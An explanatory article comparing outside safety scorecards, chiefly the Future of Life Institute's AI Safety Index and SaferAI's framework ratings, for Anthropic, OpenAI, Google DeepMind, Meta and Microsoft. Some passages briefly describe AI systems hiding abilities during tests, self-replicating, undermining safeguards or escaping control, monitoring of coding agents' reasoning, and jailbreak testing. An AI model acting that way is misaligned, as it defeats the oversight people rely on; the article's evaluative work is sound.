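# How Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft rank on external safety scorecards

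## The five companies, extreme risk and the groups that grade them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are frontier developers, meaning they build AI models that are among the most capable available. The UK government's science office, GO-Science, describes frontier models as highly capable and general-purpose. A single model may write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology.

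Several outside groups publish scorecards that compare these companies, or their models, and give them scores or grades on safety. Most of the graders are small, such as research nonprofits, university researchers and, in one case, a single person with a website. They assess different things and cover different companies, and some made their latest assessment more than a year ago.

### The companies

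Anthropic makes the Claude models. It is a standalone company and, unusually, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect part of its board. Its safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

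OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Its safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework. The company began as a nonprofit and has since taken money from outside investors. Microsoft, a prominent one, has invested billions of dollars and holds a stake that may be worth more than $100 billion, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the assistant Copilot.

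The other three developers are part of large technology companies. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and publishes the Frontier Safety Framework, belongs to Google. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put its AI teams under a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #62*). It became known in AI for its Llama models, which it released with open weights, meaning that anyone can download a model's parameters, run it and modify it. Meta's policy is the Frontier AI Framework. Microsoft publishes a Frontier Governance Framework, and its AI division announced seven in-house models in June 2026 in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, a post by the division's head (Suleyman, 2026).

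Labs that belong to a bigger company are harder to grade. Some practices, such as computer security or the treatment of whistleblowers, may reflect the parent more than the lab. Incentives also differ. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the post that launched researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, argued that a list of good actions makes OpenAI and Anthropic look better than they should, because their position in the industry is bad for safety whatever they do day to day. A lab inside a large technology company is one source of revenue among many, and Google DeepMind's staff hold shares whose value depends mostly on other things. The argument is plausible, but a rich parent can also press a lab to ship products. Most scorecards don't address these incentives and grade what companies do or publish.

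### Extreme risk, thresholds and pauses

The scorecards exist mainly because of extreme risk, meaning the risk that misuse of AI, or AI acting against human wishes, causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. Misuse would include a small group building a biological weapon with a model's help. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has learned to conceal what it can do or to get around its developer's limits.

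Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by studying accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study from the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because some harms could be global or irreversible and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. On this view, a company has to decide how it will handle a dangerous capability before it arrives, and write the decision down where others can check it.

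A safety framework does this with capability thresholds. The company names a capability that would make severe harm much more likely, tests its models for it, and commits to a response if a model has it. For example, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, quotes OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices, people with only a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. The help is judged against what the same novices could have done with the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI commits to withhold its release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to apply suitable security controls during development. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it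 could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human help. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Much depends on what "meaningful" and "sufficiently" mean. Stelling and colleagues found that companies throughout the industry tend to define the risk they will accept with similar terms, such as "severe" or "acceptable", without attaching measurable conditions. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has exceeded its own limit.

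The frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. At the end of 2025, according to METR, Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also covered, in some form, AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Google DeepMind's list was the longest and also included harmful manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Several companies have revised their frameworks since, and Meta's now has provisions on loss of control.

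A framework may contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards. All five companies had such conditions for both development and release in the frameworks that METR surveyed. Meta made one of the blunter commitments, which was to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk.

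The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". GovAI is less critical of Anthropic's revision, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. Both views can be right, because a company that drops an unrealistic promise becomes more candid but also leaves the public with one less commitment to hold it to.

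Frameworks describe what a company plans to do, so graders turn to the system card to see what it has done with a particular model. A system card, which some companies and graders call a "model card", is a report published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. If a framework commits a company to test for help with biological weapons, for example, the results should appear in the system card.

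### Why outsiders grade the companies

Much of the work that matters for safety is not public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot verify their claims independently, and that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, protecting model weights matters because a thief who copied a dangerous model's weights could remove its safeguards, but companies rarely publish what they spend or do on this security. When a commenter on Stein-Perlman's launch post said that Google protects its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic, Stein-Perlman said he shared that impression but had found no objective criterion, using public information, that would capture it.

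Governments have not always checked either. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies but created no way to monitor compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company can sign such a pledge, change nothing, and still look responsible. Before its AI Safety Summit that year, the UK government instead asked frontier developers to publish their policies and described good practice in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), so that outsiders would at least have something to compare.

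Graders hope that comparison will inform decision-makers and press the companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues say it could inform regulators looking for gaps in the law, investors judging their exposure, businesses that build on a frontier model and inherit its risks, and campaigners. The legal use is growing. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, which gives outsiders a reason to study the exact wording.

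Scorecards could put pressure on companies because companies care about their reputations, especially where they affect hiring and relations with regulators. Comparisons also leave a reluctant company fewer excuses. If one developer already publishes detailed thresholds, its rivals can hardly call them impractical. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best...* (2023), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues hoped for a "race to the top".

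How well this works is less clear. Stein-Perlman wrote at the launch of AI Lab Watch that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised weeks earlier he was not on track to get it. Later, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he described his rebuilt site as mostly a collection of information and said he did not "feel great about the numbers". Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company that wants a better score may write stronger promises for the sake of its reputation and then fail to keep them.

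### Four things a scorecard can measure

A scorecard of overall practice covers everything a company does about safety, from the tests it runs to the research it publishes. The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest such scorecard. Its experts consider 37 indicators (the individual items a scorecard examines), including whistleblower protection, user privacy, military contracts and tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch (2025) also grades practice but covers only extreme risk, so it leaves out privacy and watermarks.

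Other graders assess only written policy. SaferAI compares each company's safety framework with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It ignores system cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them. The 2023 review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues was an early, quicker exercise of the same type, in which fifteen researchers checked six companies' published policies against the UK government's 42 recommended practices.

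Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, dated no later than 31 December 2024, that each company had done what it said. A company that kept a promise privately receives a zero, as if it had ignored the promise. The researchers defend this rule on the grounds that the promises were public, but they accept that some companies may have done more than they could show.

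Finally, a grader can test how models behave instead of reading the company's documents. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, did this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It attacked four companies' models with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field, such as biology or cyberattacks. Tests like this measure the product directly, but they reveal little about how the company would respond to a danger that its models do not yet pose.

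A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A group that grades written policies gives xAI credit for the commitment, but one that checks whether companies keep their promises would mark a failure. Testing Grok 4 would show how the model behaves, but not whether xAI made or kept the commitment.

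In practice, the categories and their evidence overlap. The Future of Life Institute includes the results of several model tests in its index. It also uses SaferAI's indicators for judging frameworks, some of the evidence behind them, and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, though its own panel does the grading. Agreement among these three scorecards about a company is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

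| Scorecard | Grader | What it measures | Latest edition | Which of the five it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Overall practice | July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Overall practice on extreme risk | September 2025 | All five |
| Safety framework ratings | SaferAI | Written policy | July 2026 | All five, in the study by Stelling and colleagues |
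| UK rapid review | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Written policy | 2023 | All five |
| White House commitments study | Wang and colleagues | Promises kept | August 2025 | All five |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | Model behaviour | July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. But the study by Stelling and colleagues, which explains the method in full, assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The White House study came out in August 2025 and used evidence that was already eight months old.

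The Future of Life Institute's index does not cover Microsoft. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which the institute chose mainly for having the most capable models in public use, so no 2026 scorecard in the table compares the overall practice of all five companies. AI Lab Watch does compare them, but its last update came before Microsoft announced seven models in June 2026. For more recent ratings of Microsoft, readers have to rely on SaferAI, which rates what the company has written down.

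## The Future of Life Institute's index: grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five companies scored below 0.9.

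The points follow the American grade point scale, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and no company scored higher.

### From evidence to a score

To select companies, the institute looked mainly for developers of the most capable models, using rankings from the public leaderboard Arena on 11 April 2026, and checked that they were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research.

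Microsoft released its in-house models in June, too late to count. Because the rule selects companies that build the strongest models, a company that mostly sells another developer's models can go ungraded however many customers it has.

The 37 indicators fall into six domains. Three of these deal most directly with extreme risk, although the institute does not group them this way:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests for dangerous capabilities that a company has run on its current flagship model, and the access it has given to outside testers.
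- Safety frameworks (4 indicators) covers the company's written policy, using the indicators that SaferAI developed.
- Existential safety (4 indicators) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The other three are broader. Current harms (9 indicators) includes safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use. Information sharing (10 indicators) includes what a company discloses about its models and how it lobbies on regulation. Three of the four governance and accountability indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.

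The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from system cards, research papers, policy documents and news reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all replied, so none of the four was at a disadvantage to the others for refusing to answer.

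The evidence then went to the panel, whose members were volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The institute says it chose people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well, using a written scale. In risk assessment, for example, a B means robust tests with limited outside review, while a C means partial tests with little outside input. The scale is absolute, so every company could get an A or all could fail.

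Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. One might base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure, and another on how it has treated employees who raised concerns. This freedom makes the grades less consistent, as the institute accepts, but it also lets an expert ignore an indicator that is uninformative for a particular company, which a fixed formula would not.

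Finally, the institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, so existential safety, with four indicators, has the same weight as information sharing, with ten.

### The grades and the missing tenth of a point

These are the results for the four companies, with the domains closest to extreme risk at the top:

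| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

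Anthropic's score of 2.66 is not the average of its letter grades. In the order of the table, the grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 1.3, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55.

The likely explanation is rounding. The Future of Life Institute calls the point values "grade boundaries", which suggests that each value is the lowest score that earns its letter. A C+ would then cover scores from 2.3 up to, but not including, 2.7. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a B- and a C+ in one domain, the average would be 2.67 and the institute would publish a C+, even though two of the three reviewers gave a higher grade.

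The published figures fit this rule. It reproduces the overall grades of all nine companies in the institute's table, whereas rounding to the nearest letter would get six of them wrong. Anthropic's 2.66, for instance, is much closer to a B- than to a C+. The domain grades allow a second check. If letters mark the bottoms of bands, a company's overall score must lie between the average of the bottoms and the average of the tops. This holds for all nine companies, including the four here:

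| Company | Average if every domain is at the bottom of its band | Published score | Average if every domain is at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 2.90 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.45 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.27 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in the accompanying text. The C is correct under the same rule, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

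Because the bands are wide, companies with different scores can get the same letter. The top three companies all have a C+ in risk assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads this domain and that Anthropic leads the other five. Anthropic must therefore be slightly ahead of OpenAI in existential safety, where both have a D+. The letters also distort the gaps between companies, putting OpenAI 0.15 points ahead of Google DeepMind when the published gap is 0.27.

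### Risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety

For risk assessment, the panel looked at the tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. OpenAI also used many outside testers, including government institutes in the US and the UK, Apollo Research (which looks for deception) and SecureBio (which tests knowledge of biology). The Future of Life Institute lists only one outside tester for Opus 4.7, the UK government's AI Security Institute. One reviewer complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can carry out AI research on its own or work secretly against its developer.

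Google DeepMind's grade was slightly lower because its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less detailed. The card refers readers to a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for much of the method. However, Google DeepMind did run a study with human participants on whether the model could manipulate people's beliefs. Reviewers criticised Meta for leaving manipulation out. The institute found no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5 either, even though OpenAI was praised for its breadth.

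Meta's D+ reflects more testing than the company had done before. From these tests, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. It released the model after concluding that its safeguards reduced this risk to "moderate or lower".

Some of the evidence on Meta is inconsistent. The institute credits Meta with paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risk, but the institute's evidence sheet describes a bounty programme restricted to privacy and security flaws. The institute also writes that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use of its model, but the sheet says that Meta's testers finished before Muse Spark was widely used inside the company, whereas OpenAI's testers finished afterwards. Meta's practice looks better than OpenAI's on this point, because a dangerous model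 can do damage inside a company before customers have access to it.

None of the four scored as high as a B, partly because of two gaps in their testing. No company ran a human uplift trial on the model the panel assessed. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, which measures risk more directly than a virology quiz does. Anthropic had run them on Opus 4.6, the previous version, but not on Opus 4.7. The institute also found no company that had commissioned independent experts to check its internal test results. Outside testing is only a partial substitute, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, though both say that payment never depends on the findings.

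The companies' grades for safety frameworks vary more. Anthropic's B- is the highest, and reviewers found its framework the most detailed. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a designated officer approves decisions on development and release, and Anthropic commits to an outside review about once a year. The review will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. This is less than a full safety audit, but Google DeepMind and Meta describe no audit.

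OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The index's reviewers objected that the company's leadership can overrule the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decision, but this helps only if the board is willing to use that power.

Reviewers credited Google DeepMind for matching dangerous capabilities to levels of computer security, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. A model that could automate AI research would need stronger protection against theft than one that could help make a biological weapon. But reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind has the authority to stop a release. Meta is clearer about this, because its framework says the Chief AI Officer approves deployment. Reviewers praised Meta's analysis of how attacks might unfold but criticised its weak treatment of chemical and biological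 risks, for which it discloses no test thresholds. They also noted that its board has no stated power over deployment.

In general, reviewers thought the companies had weakened their pause commitments, and they wanted the frameworks to set numerical thresholds. The existing numbers describe the harm itself. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The thresholds meant to warn of such harm are mostly verbal descriptions of what a model can do.

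All four companies received their lowest grades in existential safety. The institute's text again differs from its table, reading "No company exceeds C-", which is true but misleading because the best grade in the table is a D+. The same sentence appears on the institute's website and in its short summary.

The institute found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for keeping control of AI as capable as humans, and no public plan from any company that quantifies the risk of losing control. The three leaders scored above Meta mainly because they do more safety research and support outside researchers more. Building on AI Lab Watch's collection, the institute counted research published between 2023 and May 2026 that is relevant to extreme risks. It found 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and 9 from Meta.

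OpenAI finished above Google DeepMind with fewer publications, so research output alone cannot explain the grades. OpenAI's monitoring may have helped. The company uses one of its most capable models to review what its coding agents do internally, including their written reasoning, and to alert staff to suspicious actions. In its framework, Google DeepMind says only that it will apply such safeguards if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable. Anthropic promises to log and analyse all critical AI development activity, but only once its models can automate research.

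Reviewers harshly criticised even the leading companies. Several said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing this risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the industry's reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. Meta received an F, although reviewers welcomed its new interest in the subject.

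The standard in this domain is very demanding. The institute wants companies to have detailed plans that are "highly likely" to soon solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. Nobody has solved this problem, so a low grade partly reflects the state of the science. The institute would reply that several of these companies expect to build superintelligence within two to five years, and that their plans should match their ambitions. The standard seems fair for judging the industry, but it makes the domain less useful for telling the top companies apart.

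### Current harms, governance and information sharing

The "current harms" grade combines benchmark results with real events, and the events seem to have mattered a good deal. Anthropic received a B- and OpenAI a C, although neither was clearly better on the four sets of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher on two from Stanford, which mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did better on the other two, which also cover traits such as honesty and fairness. Reviewers pointed to lawsuits over deaths, including one in which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that OpenAI had removed safeguards.

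Google DeepMind also received a C, partly because of lawsuits over deaths and self-harm. Several concerned chatbots from Character.AI, a separate company. The plaintiffs also sued Google because it had supplied the company with money, staff and technology. The parties later settled. Google denies responsibility for Character.AI's models, and it is debatable how much these cases reveal about safety at Google DeepMind. Another lawsuit, over the suicide of a 36-year-old man, concerns Google's own Gemini.

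The benchmark figures that the panel saw for Google DeepMind also contain errors. On AIR-Bench, one of the two Stanford benchmarks, the institute gives Gemini an average of 0.77, which cannot be right because the scores for the four risk categories range from 0.81 to 0.85. On the other, HELM Safety, the sheet shows a zero for Gemini on a test of social bias, but the published average of 0.87 is correct only if this zero is left out. These errors probably did not change the grade much, since reviewers treated benchmarks as only part of the evidence.

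None of the four sources had tested Muse Spark, so there were no benchmark results for Meta. Reviewers cited other evidence for its D-, including a New Mexico case in which a jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, with penalties of $375 million, and chatbots that engaged in sexual role-play. These are serious matters, but they are weak evidence of whether Meta could contain a model capable of helping with a biological weapon.

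Anthropic's B- might have been higher without its military work. Press reports have linked Claude to the targeting of a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people, most of them young girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved. Reviewers gave the company credit for refusing to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even though this damaged its relationship with the Pentagon. According to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google and Meta have also sought defence work. This may have lowered Anthropic's grade relative to its rivals' grades.

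Anthropic received a B in governance, a full grade above OpenAI. They are the only two of the nine companies that have published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed some details through the survey or in related documents. Reviewers liked the anonymous reporting channels and the protection for people who report breaches of a safety framework. They found much less on how a company would investigate a complaint, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero in that area.

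A company's conduct could also lower its grade. Reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not lived up to their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company. They also cited complaints of retaliation and staff dissent over military contracts at Google DeepMind. How a company treats its employees matters for extreme risk too, because an employee may be the first to notice that the company has skipped a test.

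Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got their best grades in information sharing. Anthropic's B+ is the highest grade any company received in any domain. Anthropic publishes both the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a specification, and Google DeepMind and Meta publish neither.

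Policy work widened the gap. Reviewers thought Anthropic generally supported safety regulation. They faulted OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. They described Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative on policy", in contrast with the public warnings of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Meta had a poor record on disclosure and had opposed safety regulation, though reviewers noticed a change of attitude after a leadership reshuffle.

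Some of the indicators in this domain reflect the institute's own priorities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company with sound safety practices could still decline to sign. Reviewers set their own weights, so it is impossible to know how much either indicator counted.

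### What the panel could not see

Because the institute cannot verify what companies publish, it has to assume that their official statements are true. Its dependence on public information helps companies that publish a lot. Disclosure raises the information-sharing grade directly, and it may also raise grades in the other five domains by giving reviewers evidence of good practices. A company with good but secret practices would do badly in all six domains.

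The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, because little of it is documented. It also regards its benchmarks as a minimum measure of harm, because they miss effects such as users' dependence on chatbots or the concentration of power. In both cases, the missing evidence could raise or lower a company's grade by an unknown amount.

The choice of models also limits the index. Anthropic had already described a stronger model than Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. A company's strongest model may pose the greatest risk, even if few customers can use it. The panel considered Mythos when it assessed Anthropic's broader strategy, but the grade for risk assessment mainly covers the tests of Opus 4.7. The panel also did not assess the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed on 26 June,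 after the cutoff for evidence.

The institute acknowledges that the reviewers' own views also affect the grades. On its website, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Russell says the race for more capable models has become more extreme. Reviewers less worried about extreme risk might have given higher grades, especially in existential safety. They might well have ranked the companies in the same order, though, because even a lenient reviewer would see that Anthropic has published more than Meta.

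The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may encourage reviewers to be frank about companies that fund or employ people in their field, but readers see only averages and a selection of anonymous comments. A C+ could mean that everyone gave roughly a C+, or that some reviewers gave an A and others a D. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's lead reflects a shared view or high grades from one or two reviewers.

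## SaferAI's ratings: scores for written safety frameworks

SaferAI grades only each company's safety framework. It doesn't consider lawsuits, benchmark results or survey answers, all of which influenced the Future of Life Institute's panel. Anthropic still comes first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and Microsoft with 18%.

The scores come from the study by Stelling and colleagues of the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they promised to around the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The median score was 18%, so Microsoft is typical of the twelve even though it ranks last of the five.

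| Dimension (each 25% of the total) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 7% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 13% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 28% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 25% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The researchers read version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, from April, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1, from July, as the versions in force that autumn.

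Anthropic's first place is for a policy that is no longer in force. In February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Under SaferAI's weights, the promise was worth about 1.6 points, more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The scores also predate SaferAI's July 2026 update of its ratings.

### From a sentence to a score

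SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four areas. Risk identification covers finding dangers and working out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers deciding how much risk to accept and which test results would show that a model is near that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

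SaferAI gives each company a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework contains nothing on the subject, 50% means it has decent detail but important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. SaferAI then averages the scores, giving more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

SaferAI gives less credit to a company that writes "we may consider" a safeguard than to one that writes "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to "may consider". On some criteria, a commitment to outside audits can make up for vague wording, since an auditor could check what the company does.

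One criterion is whether a company clearly states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, for every type of danger it covers. A company can describe a scenario instead of giving numbers. Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through large-scale fraud, and SaferAI gave it 75%. Google DeepMind got 10%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it declines to say what level of misalignment risk it would accept because it considers those thresholds exploratory. OpenAI got 50%, and Anthropic and Microsoft got 25% each.

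The criterion counts for about 2.3% of the overall score. It makes up a third of the mark for defining a risk tolerance, that mark makes up 80% of its group, the group makes up 35% of its dimension, and the dimension makes up a quarter of the total. Meta's 75% on the criterion adds 1.75 points to its total, while Google DeepMind's 10% adds 0.23. The difference of about 1.5 points is larger than Meta's overall lead over Google DeepMind.

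The two other criteria for defining a tolerance are much harder to meet because they require probabilities. For example, a company might state that it will accept less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10% on either criterion. OpenAI got 10% on one of them for putting numbers on severe harm, but it doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it held back a model. Meta's low scores on these criteria reduce its overall risk tolerance score to 22%, which is still the highest of the twelve companies.

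One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the marks for consistency. For each of the 780 marks, SaferAI published its reasoning, the relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement, so a company that thinks SaferAI has misread its framework can point to the sentence in question. This is an advantage over the Future of Life Institute's index, which keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

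### Where the five companies gain and lose marks

OpenAI leads on risk identification, mainly because it covers the known dangers well. It divides the risk of models acting on their own into specific dangers, including models replicating themselves, hiding their abilities during tests or undermining safeguards. None of the five companies commits to looking for unknown types of risk before release, and all five scored zero for this. Microsoft scored 7%, largely because it doesn't publish an account of how the dangers it lists could lead to harm or explain why it left others out.

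Risk analysis is the weakest dimension across the industry. SaferAI wants companies to specify how strong a model's safeguards must be once it reaches a given capability threshold. Companies are better at defining the capability thresholds than the safeguards they require. OpenAI even quantifies one of its capability thresholds, which a model would cross if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. But no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI also scored only 10% for stating how secure its models must be against theft at each capability level.

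In risk treatment, Anthropic received the only perfect mark in the study, for committing to repeat its tests at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power behind its models grows by a set amount. OpenAI got zero on that criterion but 90% for its methods of drawing out a model's full abilities, which matter because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Microsoft scored higher than Meta and Google DeepMind in risk treatment overall, partly because of its detailed security measures and its promise to retest models at least every six months.

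Companies scored much lower on what SaferAI calls assurance processes, which are ways of showing that a model would not cause harm even if it could. These are the main defence against loss of control. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and the median was 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do. Like the Future of Life Institute's grades for existential safety, these low scores partly reflect the state of the science.

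Governance accounts for most of Anthropic's advantage over the other companies. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy and an oversight body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI scored 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee, but only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but includes no promise to protect those who use it. Google DeepMind came last of the five in governance. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils, but the version SaferAI read mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

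Microsoft has the opposite profile to Meta. It describes its governance better than any other company in the study. It names senior executives responsible for risks and places its framework under independent internal audit, both familiar practices at a large corporation. Microsoft ranks last of the five because it has written much less about the dangers themselves.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

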